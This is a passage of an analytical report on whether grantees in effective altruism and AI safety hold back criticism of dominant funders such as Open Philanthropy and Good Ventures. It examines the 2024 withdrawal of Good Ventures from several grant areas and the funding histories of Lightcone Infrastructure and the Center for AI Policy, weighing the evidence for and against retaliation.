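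A commenter in the same thread gave a first-hand account of a confidential talk in 2018 by roughly two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers took seriously the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon, but they insisted on secrecy because, they said, publicity would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. They were worried about how others would use the information, not about losing money, so the episode doesn't support any of the premises about grantees' fear.

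### Anonymous accounts

The longest anonymous account is "Doing EA Better", a post of more than 20,000 words that about ten community members published in January 2023. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most were either living on savings while applying for funding or doing short-term, grant-dependent work. They expected many readers to agree with much of the post but said these people had kept quiet because speaking up would endanger their careers, their access to EA spaces and their chances of ever getting funded again. They wrote that they were "anonymous for a reason" and that the same considerations applied to them.

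In the authors' experience, the community welcomed shallow critiques, which propose small technical adjustments in the community's own language, but resisted deep ones, which call for significant change or criticize prominent people. They also reported that critics had learned to present objections as naive questions, watch their tone and add constant reassurances. If that is right, some of the mild criticism on the forum comes from people who hold stronger views.

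Their reasoning about funders is more careful than their conclusion that most people's only robust strategy is to "keep your mouth shut". They accepted that funders were sincere in saying they valued pluralism, but doubted that this would hold in practice. They based their doubts on which projects got money, how similar the grantmakers' backgrounds and opinions were, how close donors were to leading scholars, and what they had heard about superiors pressuring people who wrote deep critiques. None of these observations shows that a funder turned down a critic for criticizing, but they do show how people could come to believe that funders punish critics even if no funder has done so.

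"Doing EA Better" supports the premises that grantees depend on few funders, that they believe criticism would hurt them, and that this belief changes what they say. It is fairly direct evidence for the last two, because its authors were explaining why they hid their own names. But nobody can check who they were, and they may not be wholly independent witnesses. They used Cremer and Kemp's term "techno-utopian approach", so the pressure they had heard about may include the pressure on "Democratising Risk".

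They also gave an example relevant to whether the missing criticism is valuable. In 2022 someone entered a criticism contest with an essay warning of the risks in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then one of the movement's largest donors, and FTX, the exchange he founded, collapsed that November. The essay's author used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions, and the essay won nothing. Before the collapse, someone else posted a comment with evidence for being wary of Bankman-Fried, but readers voted it down heavily and the commenter eventually deleted it.

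This is the testimony's best example of criticism that turned out to matter, but it is less clear that fear kept it from having an effect. The essay was published and the comment was public for a time, so people could have acted on them. The pseudonym protected the author, but an essay by an unknown person is easy to pass over. This somewhat supports the premise that anonymous criticism doesn't fully replace signed criticism.

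### Pressure to take AI risk seriously

People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated also report pressure. The subject came up when an Open Philanthropy staff member responded to Yudkowsky's complaint that many people in EA understate the risk because of what they can say in polite company. The staff member said this wasn't true of him. He had believed since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, and he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how confident anyone could be.

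A skeptic of AI risk answered that there was also "massive social pressure" in EA to take the arguments for catastrophe seriously. The skeptic thought it was not uncommon for people who secretly suspected the arguments were nonsense to say diplomatically that the risk was worryingly high. That would be preference falsification, which goes further than staying silent. However, the skeptic was describing other people and didn't name any of them.

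In a reply to another forum user, MacAskill wrote that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of existential risk from AI. He worried most that he might have had very different views in a different social environment. His concern was that the group had shaped his beliefs, not that he was hiding them. If one of the movement's founders feels such pressure, it can't come only from the need for a grant.

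Another skeptic disagreed that the pressure was massive. This person held views that are close to taboo among people who work on AI risk. They would accept a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe for faster progress, and were fairly relaxed about humans losing control to AI. They didn't feel much censored or maligned, but said their arguments had "largely been ignored". One user questioned how representative this was, since the skeptic's estimate of the risk was close to the community's median. The skeptic replied that their values and their picture of the danger were still far from the usual ones.

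In early 2026, a commenter who read the forum almost every day also described critics being ignored. The commenter had noticed about one post a month since the FTX collapse on how money and power shape the movement. These posts typically got 20 to 50 upvotes, but almost nobody powerful replied. People who are ignored have not censored themselves, so these two accounts count against the premise that fear stops criticism from appearing. They also weaken the hope that other people's criticism will make up for what grantees leave out, because funders have to read criticism before it can change their decisions.

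One participant in the discussion pointed out that skeptics may soften their views inside EA while believers soften theirs outside it. The same person warned that people at both ends of any range of opinion tend to feel censored. For example, if most of a group wants a minimum wage of $15 an hour, those who want $0 and those who want $40 may both feel pressure to moderate what they say. Complaints from both sides may therefore come from being in a minority, whether or not there is a dominant funder.

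### Why the accounts don't give a rate

Public accounts don't show how common holding back is, because people who are still afraid mostly don't write about it. If ten people had publicly described holding back, they could be half of the 20 who held back, or 2% of 500. Cremer reported that "many" people had thanked her privately, but she could hardly list them. "Doing EA Better" has ten authors and an unknown number of silent sympathizers.

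The total could also be too high. Someone who loses a grant for an ordinary reason may sincerely blame a critical post they wrote. They also have more motive to write about it than a grantee who criticized a funder and got renewed. One forum user's post on AI safety drew downvotes within hours and no comments. The user concluded that dissent was unwelcome, but conceded that the post's argument might have been baseless. Grantees who have never felt pressure rarely think to say so. The skeptic who felt ignored but not censored spoke up only because someone else had raised the subject.

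These two errors push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Retelling adds a third error, since one incident can reach the public through its victim, a friend and an anonymous post, and look like three. People who speak under their own names are also likely to be bolder or to have better alternatives than those who don't, so even a complete list of their experiences would be poor evidence of a typical grantee's. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose a defined group of grantees in advance and ask all of them, including those with no complaints.

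## Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from grant areas and its effects

On June 14, 2024, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures would stop funding several whole areas of work, not just individual grants. Neither organization presented the withdrawal as a response to criticism, but grantees saw how suddenly their largest donor could change course. In the long argument that followed, Moskovitz conceded that his decisions had had a chilling effect.

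### The announcement

Good Ventures said the work it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wasn't closing any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas, but by default it would not enter new areas in the near term. Open Philanthropy's totals imply that Good Ventures gave roughly $600 million through Open Philanthropy in 2024, so 5% would be about $30 million a year.

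Good Ventures explained that it had added many areas quickly while trying to give fast enough for its founders to spend down their fortune. It said it had not planned properly for the time and energy each new area took from its leaders. It apologized to the grantees, whom it had already notified, and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

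Berger apologized to the same grantees for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He warned that recommendations that would use up Good Ventures' attention would face a higher bar, and he called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger answered that its staff had never had complete freedom, but that Good Ventures had not deferred to them on the costs and benefits of this decision.

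One anonymous commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's own leaders also wanted to drop these areas. The commenter had heard that staff were told the organization was no longer doing such work, not that it needed another donor for it. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to funding the work with other people's money and planned to look for donors.

### The areas that lost support

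Readers asked for a list of the areas, but neither organization published one with the announcement. Outsiders know about the areas only from Berger's single example, grantees who described their own losses, and critics.

| Area | Who named it in public | Position after October 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Berger | Good Ventures open to recommendations |
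| Wild animal welfare | Wild Animal Initiative, Rethink Priorities | No change announced |
| Invertebrate welfare, including farmed shrimp and insects | Rethink Priorities, Shrimp Welfare Project | No change announced |
| Building the rationality community | Habryka; Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for it | No change announced |
| Right-of-center policy work | Habryka, though another EA leader denied it | Open to a wider range of AI policy work, case by case |
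| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | A critic on LessWrong | No change announced |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-run prospects) | The same critic, as a guess | Open to a wider range, case by case |

Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so it was not strictly an exit.

The entry on right-of-center policy is the most disputed. It came up again when *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, November 2024) asked affected groups to share their stories. One answer reposted a comment by Habryka, who believed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work "even slightly right of center" because of Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party. Habryka labeled the comment speculation, though he was confident of the broad trends.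 Zachary Robinson, who led another EA organization, replied only, "This is false."

Habryka had also made a narrower version of the claim. He wrote that Open Philanthropy did fund explicitly bipartisan groups and that many of its staff would have liked to fund more organizations on the right, but that Moskovitz's constraints mostly prevented it. The counterexamples people offered don't settle the matter. One was a Norwegian think tank. A commenter in Tremlett's thread also listed three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and support in 2021 for a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union. The 2021 grant came well before the exit, so it is weak evidence of what Good Ventures would fund afterward.

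Habryka then had a language model sort the 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had published for 2024. It classified none as going to right-of-center American policy groups and 11, about 7%, as going to left-of-center policy work. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, objected that the model had counted housing, global health and animal advocacy as left-wing, which wasn't really the point. The test was also weak because a funder can have no right-leaning grantees in a given year without having a rule against them. Berger's October 2025 statement that Good Ventures was now open to "a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy work is better evidence. It implies that Good Ventures had been limiting such work but hadn't ruled out all of it.

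### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions in the thread under Berger's post. The forum now labels his comments as anonymous, but several replies address him by name.

He wrote that he spends some energy on every area Good Ventures funds, and that this is harder when he lacks conviction. He gave insect welfare as an example. He had thought about it for a long time and could imagine being persuaded to fund it over work on chickens, cows or pigs, but he hadn't been yet. The sums were small, and he would rather have someone who felt strongly about it take over. He also worried about retribution for his political giving, but he believed in it enough to accept that.

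Moskovitz also felt responsible for whatever his money led to. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city knew him as a Boudin backer and disliked him for it. A public clarification helped only a little. He wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to find that someone he loathed had been given a platform, and then discover that he had paid for it.

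Moskovitz first tried to make narrower cuts, but gave up because he couldn't predict well enough how a grant would turn out when it was made, and he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. He left the areas where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. He still thought the work was generally valuable in expectation, but wrote that he didn't want to be responsible for the rationality community even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

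Many readers summed up the reasons for the withdrawal as a fear of bad publicity. Moskovitz had encouraged this reading by telling Habryka that his guess about the reasons was "basically right". Habryka had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna cared about things that harm their public reputation "or are generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them. Moskovitz later said he had been agreeing with the part after "or". He called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow frame, saying that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more finite than money. He asked people to quote rather than paraphrase him, and wrote that he felt incapable of being heard correctly and would stop commenting.

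His objection is fair, because the insect welfare example has little to do with publicity. But reputation was clearly among his reasons. In the same reply to Habryka, he wrote that the work hurt the EA "brand". For example, he said research on digital minds could make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later said this example wasn't about reputation, and he withdrew part of the comment because people had misunderstood it. A commenter who had followed the whole exchange thought readers were mostly engaging in good faith and that it was hard to tell what he believed.

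### How critics read the decision

Habryka thought that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. In his view, Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the work was valuable, and Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. He also disputed that Good Ventures was just reducing its number of priorities, because his own organization, Lightcone, could no longer get a grant although it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. He concluded that the new policy was closer to a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions.

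The critic on LessWrong also wrote that a group doing any work in a forbidden area could lose funding for everything else it did, with occasional exceptions when the forbidden work was a small part of the total. The critic said that several Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed this. None of them did so publicly, but Moskovitz's account partly fits, since he told Habryka that "broad strokes" had been necessary to get rid of the areas that were causing problems.

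Another commenter doubted that the exits would protect anyone's reputation, because most of the bad press about EA over the previous year had concerned FTX, billionaire philanthropy and the risk of human extinction from AI, and Good Ventures was continuing its work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

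Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed less about the facts than the tone of the thread suggests. Both said that Moskovitz had stopped delegating and had dropped work he found burdensome to be associated with, even when he thought it might do good. Moskovitz saw this as taking responsibility for his own money. Habryka thought that AI risk was too complicated for a donor to decide in advance what conclusions people could reach about it.

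### The chilling effect he conceded

Moskovitz said "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions" in a conversation with Habryka about Open Philanthropy's employees. Habryka had said that he respected many of them but had grievances against the organization. Moskovitz replied that people at Open Philanthropy held differing opinions. As far as he knew, it hadn't fired anyone over the changes, so many people there presumably still agreed with Habryka and disagreed with Moskovitz.

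He then deferred to Habryka's "read of their feelings and beliefs" because he didn't work out of Open Philanthropy's office. Habryka thanked him and said he might get in touch over the coming months or years about any chilling effects he noticed.

Moskovitz had no separate knowledge of how the staff felt, so his concession adds little to Habryka's account, even though people rarely admit to things that reflect badly on them. Habryka was already a critic. The concession also concerned staff, not grantees, and neither man specified whether staff were afraid to disagree with Moskovitz, to recommend unusual grants or to speak publicly.

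An effect on staff could still reach grantees. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that a good project's reputational risk now had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's employees didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, grantmakers would turn away some projects that the donor might have accepted, and grantees would learn to avoid more than the donor had asked them to.

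### What happened to the organizations

The cuts were small for Good Ventures but large for some of the groups that lost its funding. Wild Animal Initiative, which researches wild animal welfare and funds academics who study it, got about half its budget from grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. One of these was $2.5 million for regrants and fellowships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Wild Animal Initiative academic field building*. The last grant provided $2 million a year until June 30, 2026, about two years after the announcement.

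By November 2024, the Navigation Fund, a foundation launched the year before, had made a non-binding commitment to support the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team had to drop, through the end of 2026. For Wild Animal Initiative, this meant about $1 million for the second half of 2026. Its executive director still expected substantial cuts, probably to a budget of about $2.4 million a year, and expected them to affect mostly the academics it funded rather than its own staff.

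According to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*, the group planned to regrant $670,000 to academics instead of $2 million, because it wasn't sure it could sustain the program. Three people left the organization in 2024, but it didn't describe the departures as layoffs. The overall budget held up much better than the director had feared. *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026*, from late 2025, gives a budget of $3.77 million for 2025 and a target of $4.1 million for 2026. The group was $267,000 short of that target and hoped to hire two people. One of them would raise money from foundations outside EA, a few of which had just made their first grants to the group.

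Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps producers stun shrimp before slaughter, was more exposed to the withdrawal because Open Philanthropy supplied 80% to 90% of its money. According to figures a reader compiled for *How much funding do invertebrate welfare organizations get?* (Eevee, 2024), Open Philanthropy granted the project $300,000 in 2022 and $2 million in 2023. The last grant ran to the end of 2025, and the Navigation Fund agreed to cover about one more year.

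Good Ventures gave New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program a $200,000 "exit grant" in July 2024, according to *New York University* (2024), an entry in the foundation's grants database. The Navigation Fund then funded the program for another year and a half at about $200,000 a year.

The think tank Rethink Priorities did less well. The Navigation Fund agreed to sustain its work on insects through 2026, but in a November 2024 answer in Tremlett's thread, Kieran Greig wrote that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Greig also estimated, speculatively, that the exit had cost the organization significant funding for research on digital minds. It had raised some replacement funding but had no long-term commitments.

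Open Philanthropy had also funded several scientists who study insect welfare. Fischer, Waldhorn and Rowe launched the Arthropoda Foundation, a fund for such research, on the same day as Berger's announcement (*Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*, 2024). Five months later, Fischer wrote that the fund hadn't yet replaced all the lost money.

Leaf, which works with high-school students, partly blamed its funding shortage on a new Open Philanthropy policy against community-building grants aimed at minors. It knew of no funder that had stepped in. Leaf's director attributed the policy to Open Philanthropy, so it may not have been part of Good Ventures' withdrawal.

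These accounts are some evidence against the premise that grantees can't replace a dominant funder, since one new foundation rescued several organizations within five months. However, most of the rescued work was on animals, and some of the groups were left dependent on a different single donor. The Navigation Fund also committed funding only through the end of 2026, and planned to decide late that year whether to continue.

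Open Philanthropy also stepped up its search for other donors, hiring its first director of partnerships in December 2024. But the biggest success it described in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* was a $104 million fund to reduce lead poisoning, which would not help an AI safety group looking for a second donor.

### The partial reversal

On October 1, 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures was open to supporting work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of work on right-of-center AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy, though only case by case for now. Berger didn't think this was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors. He encouraged people to bring Open Philanthropy promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

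The update came less than 16 months after the exit. Berger gave no reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public objections helped, whether staff persuaded the donors in private, or whether Moskovitz and Tuna had more time. He did not mention animals or the rationality community. Later that year, Wild Animal Initiative was still writing that Open Philanthropy no longer funded its field.

### What grantees could learn from it

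As far as the public record shows, Good Ventures did not withdraw in retaliation. The animal welfare groups that lost money reported no earlier quarrel with their funder, and Good Ventures praised their work as it left. Lightcone's case is harder to judge because its leader had long criticized Open Philanthropy.

In the simple model of a grantee's decision, an exit like this shouldn't make grantees quieter. The grantee in the earlier example put its chance of losing its grant at 30% if it stayed silent and 35% if it published a critical post. After watching the exit, it might raise these figures to 40% and 45%. Its position is worse, but speaking still adds only five percentage points to its risk. The exit might even make silence look less useful, since groups that had stayed on good terms with the funder lost their grants anyway.

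However, the reasons Moskovitz gave could make the gap wider. If he drops work that takes too much of his energy, a grantee may worry that arguing with him in public will make its area more tiring to support. He reinforced this by explaining that the "attack surface" he had written about reducing meant attacks from people in EA who wanted to debate which areas he should fund. Nobody threatened anyone, and he may never have counted a critical post against a grantee. But a cautious director could easily conclude from his comments that criticism is one of the things he was trying to reduce.

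In the thread, however, he answered people who objected to the decision, apologized to Habryka for putting words in his mouth, and said he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board. A grantee could reasonably conclude that he tolerates criticism, but could also notice that he ended by calling it a mistake to have spoken up at all.

The exit gave grantees a more direct reason to be careful about what they worked on and whom they worked with. Habryka predicted that AI policy groups would avoid engaging with the political right for fear of losing all their money. A group that avoided the right against its own judgment would be censoring itself even if it had no complaint about its funder, so counting only withheld criticism would miss this kind of self-censorship. According to Wild Animal Initiative's director, the Navigation Fund, which was helping groups affected by the exit, did not publish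 a list of them because at least one thought being named would hurt its image.

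## What happened to grantees who criticized their funder

The organizations run by the two best-documented critics both fared badly, but retaliation is a less likely cause than it first appears. Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, lost its Good Ventures funding when Good Ventures dropped a whole category of work, and it can no longer get grants there. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, closed in 2025 while its director was publishing a long series of posts on how AI safety funders make decisions, but funders had refused to support it before the posts appeared.

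### What would count as retaliation

An outsider trying to establish retaliation would want evidence that the people deciding knew of the criticism beforehand, and that the grantee then got less than it could otherwise have expected. Since that could still be a coincidence, there should also be similar grantees who kept quiet and did better, or someone with inside knowledge who confirms that the criticism affected the decision. Ordinary explanations, such as poor results or a tight budget, should fit the decision clearly worse than retaliation does.

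The order of events matters because losing funding also causes criticism. A group whose grant has just ended has a grievance and much less to lose by airing it. Suppose that 20 of 100 grantees lose their funding for ordinary reasons, and 30% of them then publish a complaint, as do 5% of the 80 whose grants are renewed. Six of the ten critics, or 60%, would have lost funding, compared with about 16% of the other grantees, even though no funder had punished anyone.

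Several public complaints fit this pattern. The research group Apart Research partly blamed its last-minute search for money on limited engagement from Open Philanthropy. In December 2025, Yudkowsky complained about grantees flattering Open Philanthropy. At least a year earlier, Habryka had listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, among the groups that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support.

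### How Lightcone lost its funders

Besides LessWrong, Lightcone runs the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. It also owns Lighthaven, a Berkeley hotel that it bought for $16.5 million and renovated into a conference campus for about $6 million. Its three big funders were Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Bankman-Fried's exchange. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists two Open Philanthropy grants from September 2022 worth $4.5 million over two years, although the site marks the entry as having failed its source check.

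In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that after FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. He also wrote that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. As Habryka understood the rule, almost any amount of "rationality community building" disqualified an organization. He was unsure of the exact boundaries, but wrote that Lightcone was "solidly out".

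The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept funding Lightcone, with limits. About half of the fund's recommenders typically had to sit out decisions about Lightcone because of conflicts of interest, often friendships. Tallinn had also helped pay for a settlement with the FTX estate, and in return planned to pay only half of any future recommended grants until he had withheld $1.29 million. Habryka estimated, "extremely roughly", that all this left Lightcone with a sixth of the funding it had in 2022. Its annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. Donations from individuals, including $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, helped it survive 2023.

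Good Ventures was only one cause of Lightcone's trouble. FTX's collapse and the recusals were unrelated to anything Habryka said about funders.

### Why Good Ventures stopped

Lightcone lost funding as part of the withdrawal that Good Ventures announced in June 2024, when Moskovitz said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community. Habryka was already a critic of Open Philanthropy by then, so the order of events doesn't rule out retaliation.

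Poor performance is not a convincing explanation. Open Philanthropy had asked people it thought were doing good work in areas such as AI safety what had helped them. It weighted their answers by the impact it expected them to have and compared the results with costs. According to Habryka, one unit of impact in the 2020 survey cost $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Only SPARC, a program run mostly by volunteers, did better than LessWrong, at $9. Lightcone's appeal for 2026 also quoted a grantmaker who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to it and still thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for the field.

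Groups with no comparable quarrel seem to have lost support too, so the criticism isn't a convincing explanation either. Habryka's list of organizations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy money included both SPARC and the Center for Applied Rationality, the best and worst performers among the five in that part of the survey. A rule against the whole category would explain why both were excluded, and it would explain Lightcone's loss without reference to Habryka's opinions.

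Moskovitz may have had other motives. One commenter, who admitted to knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz's main objection was moral, and that he didn't want to support, even indirectly, a community he thought tolerated racism. That would fit his remark about not wanting to discover that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. It would have been a reason to leave even if Lightcone had never criticized him.

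The best evidence for retaliation is something Moskovitz wrote when he declined to give details of his decisions. He complained that the attitude in EA was "give an inch, fight a mile" and said he would choose to be "less legible instead". By his own account, then, criticism made him less willing to explain his decisions, but he didn't say it had influenced which groups lost their grants.

### Habryka's claims about critics

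Habryka, himself a critic, guessed in late 2024 that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics but that a grantee could lose its funding for attacking Good Ventures or Moskovitz. He thought criticizing Open Philanthropy also made Good Ventures money less likely, "though much less so". He gave no example of a grant lost this way.

His podcast interview that April with Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), suggests a way it could happen. He said Moskovitz had grown more concerned about his own reputation starting around mid-2023 or early 2024. Since then, he said, projects had needed to be *obviously* low in reputational risk, because staff had little chance to argue for exceptions.

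If that is right, a critic could lose money without anyone wanting to punish them. Suppose a program officer can bring perhaps two awkward cases a year to Moskovitz. A grantee who criticized him last month is an awkward case, so the officer recommends somebody else. Moskovitz never hears about it, though he might have approved the grant if he had.

This mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed, and Habryka's record of predicting Open Philanthropy's decisions is mixed. In 2024 he guessed, while stressing that he was quite uncertain, that Redwood Research could not get Open Philanthropy's money. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. The constraints may have loosened after his guess, or they may never have been as tight as he thought.

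The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record an episode. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts linked to and read aloud at the end of the episode with Habryka. They also offered to record another episode with anyone who wanted to argue against him. Some months earlier, a senior Open Philanthropy staff member had written that most outside guesses about why it declined particular grants were wrong.

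Habryka continued to criticize Open Philanthropy after losing the funding. In the LessWrong discussion of the podcast, he wrote that he thought its overall effect had been bad. He thought so even after allowing for the constraints from Good Ventures, but was much less confident of that.

### Lightcone's position in 2026

Lightcone Infrastructure spent a net $3.1 million in 2025, almost exactly what donors gave it. It needed about $2 million to continue as usual in 2026 and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had raised $1,457,155, just above that minimum. Some donors may have given through other channels.

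Moskovitz also funded one of Habryka's projects again in 2026, as an initial donor to Lightcone Commons. By then Habryka had been criticizing him in public for about two years. Moskovitz's contribution went to a new fund, not to LessWrong, and it doesn't show that Lightcone's own grants would resume. But a donor determined to punish Habryka would be unlikely to help him start a fund. The contribution is the clearest known example of a major AI safety donor funding a project led by someone who had criticized him by name.

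### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, mainly mandatory audits of the most advanced AI models. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers and had ten staff by January 2025. In 2024, several donors wrote CAIP six-figure checks after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half.

In a forum post that May, CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote that the organization had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. It had unsuccessfully sought money from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI and two individuals, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP's reputation among funders seemed to have "quietly plummeted".

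This was the first of seven posts in a series. He argued that funders paid for far too much research and too little advocacy, and that their grantmaking staff had little experience of politics or mainstream philanthropy. The last post, which he was writing in June 2025, criticized funders for judging applications by intuition instead of scoring them against written criteria. He sent it to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it, and several people offered corrections. He wrote that he would gladly buy the donors a drink, and he referred to individual grantmakers by letters and numbers rather than names.

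Green-Lowe's criticism can't explain the refusals he listed in May, because the series hadn't begun. The Long-Term Future Fund had already turned CAIP down in March 2024, more than a year earlier. CAIP's staff may have annoyed funders in private before then, but Green-Lowe didn't claim this, and the refusals surprised him.

The funders gave brief reasons. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes" and said its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. It also had an "especially high bar" for groups with CAIP's tax status, which allows more lobbying but means donors can't deduct their gifts. Longview said its donors couldn't afford to fund all the better opportunities it knew of in AI policy. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter, though one of its managers later told Green-Lowe he worried that CAIP was blurring the distinction between the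 risk of human extinction and more ordinary failures of AI.

People close to CAIP offered further explanations. A former colleague of Green-Lowe's wrote after the closure that CAIP had hired too quickly and put some people in roles that didn't suit them. Disagreements about direction had contributed to two founding members leaving early. Several people familiar with the funding world told this colleague that such problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The colleague still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Green-Lowe commented that much of the blame lay with an early colleague who had lost interest in CAIP, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read far too much into this. A lobbyist who knew Green-Lowe suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their funders had put donors off.

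The series might have hurt CAIP's remaining chances. In May, Green-Lowe still hoped for money from five sources, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But any grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably not have arrived before September, and CAIP had stopped operating by the time he published the last post. Green-Lowe wrote that he was willing to return full-time if enough funding appeared. If a funder rejected a new project of his that it would otherwise have supported, that would be much better evidence of retaliation than CAIP's closure.

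The timing of the series may also reflect self-censorship. Green-Lowe published his harshest assessment of the funders after they had refused him, when CAIP had little left to lose. He says he had no idea anything was wrong while the checks were arriving, which may explain his earlier silence. But a funder that hears this kind of criticism only from applicants it has rejected can easily dismiss it as resentment.

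### Critics who kept their funding

Examples of grantees who criticized a funder and carried on as before are harder to find, perhaps partly because people rarely write about uneventful grant renewals.

Habryka is the best candidate for an example, because he has openly discussed the shortcomings of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) while depending on it. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a recorded conversation with Austin Chen that began with the idea of a "better SFF", he proposed a system for distributing money that would require less trust. SFF has remained one of the main institutional supporters of Habryka's organization, Lightcone. However, Lightcone also helped build the software SFF uses to allocate grants, so his suggestions may have sounded more like a colleague's advice than criticism. It's also unclear whether SFF made any major funding decision about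 Lightcone after that conversation.

Cremer and Kemp are a weaker example. When Cremer described how writing "Democratising Risk" had hurt her and Kemp, she didn't mention a lost grant. But she was writing just as the paper came out, and a funder that wanted to punish them would have had to wait for their next application.

Habryka's concession that Open Philanthropy works with its harsh critics may be stronger evidence than either example, because he had good reason to deny it and had talked to many of its staff and grantees. But he didn't name the critics, so readers can't check what happened to their funding.

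| Case | Criticism | Funding before | What happened afterward | Funder's stated reason | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone and Good Ventures | Habryka criticized Open Philanthropy before the exit, and Moskovitz at length from June 2024 | $4.5 million over two years, recommended in 2022 | No more grants to Lightcone; Moskovitz helped fund Lightcone Commons in 2026 | Moskovitz didn't want to be responsible for the rationality community | Retaliation; moral objections; reputation |
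| CAIP and the funders that refused it | Seven posts, starting in May 2025 | Six-figure checks from several donors in 2024 | Refusals came before the posts; CAIP closed in 2025 | Doubts about its lobbying; better uses for the money | Staff turnover; press coverage; a preference for research |
| Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Habryka publicly discussed how to build something better | One of Lightcone's three big funders | Continued support, including matching for the 2026 fundraiser | None needed | The two organizations work closely together |
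| Cremer and Kemp | "Democratising Risk", December 2021 | Open Philanthropy funded Cremer's institute but not Kemp's | No lost grant reported at the time | None needed | Too early to tell when Cremer wrote |

None of these cases meets the standard for retaliation. CAIP's case doesn't meet it because of the order of events. Lightcone's comes closest, because Habryka was a known critic when Lightcone lost its funding, but other groups in the same category lost theirs too, and no insider has said that his criticism made a difference.

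Four cases are too few to show that retaliation is rare. Even if all four were fair tests, a funder that punished one critic in five would have about a 41% chance of punishing none of the four. The cases also aren't a random sample. Habryka and Green-Lowe are unusually willing to discuss their finances in public, and both were too prominent for a funder to drop without anyone noticing. Retaliation against a small, little-known group would leave far less evidence.

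## How reputation links grants, jobs and friendships

People who work on AI safety often know each other well, so a funder's low opinion of a critic can spread to people who never read the criticism. Another grantmaker may hear it when asking for a reference, and an employer may hear it before an interview. Criticizing a funder could therefore hurt someone's chances of getting grants or jobs elsewhere, even if the funder never meant to punish them.

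### How few people decide

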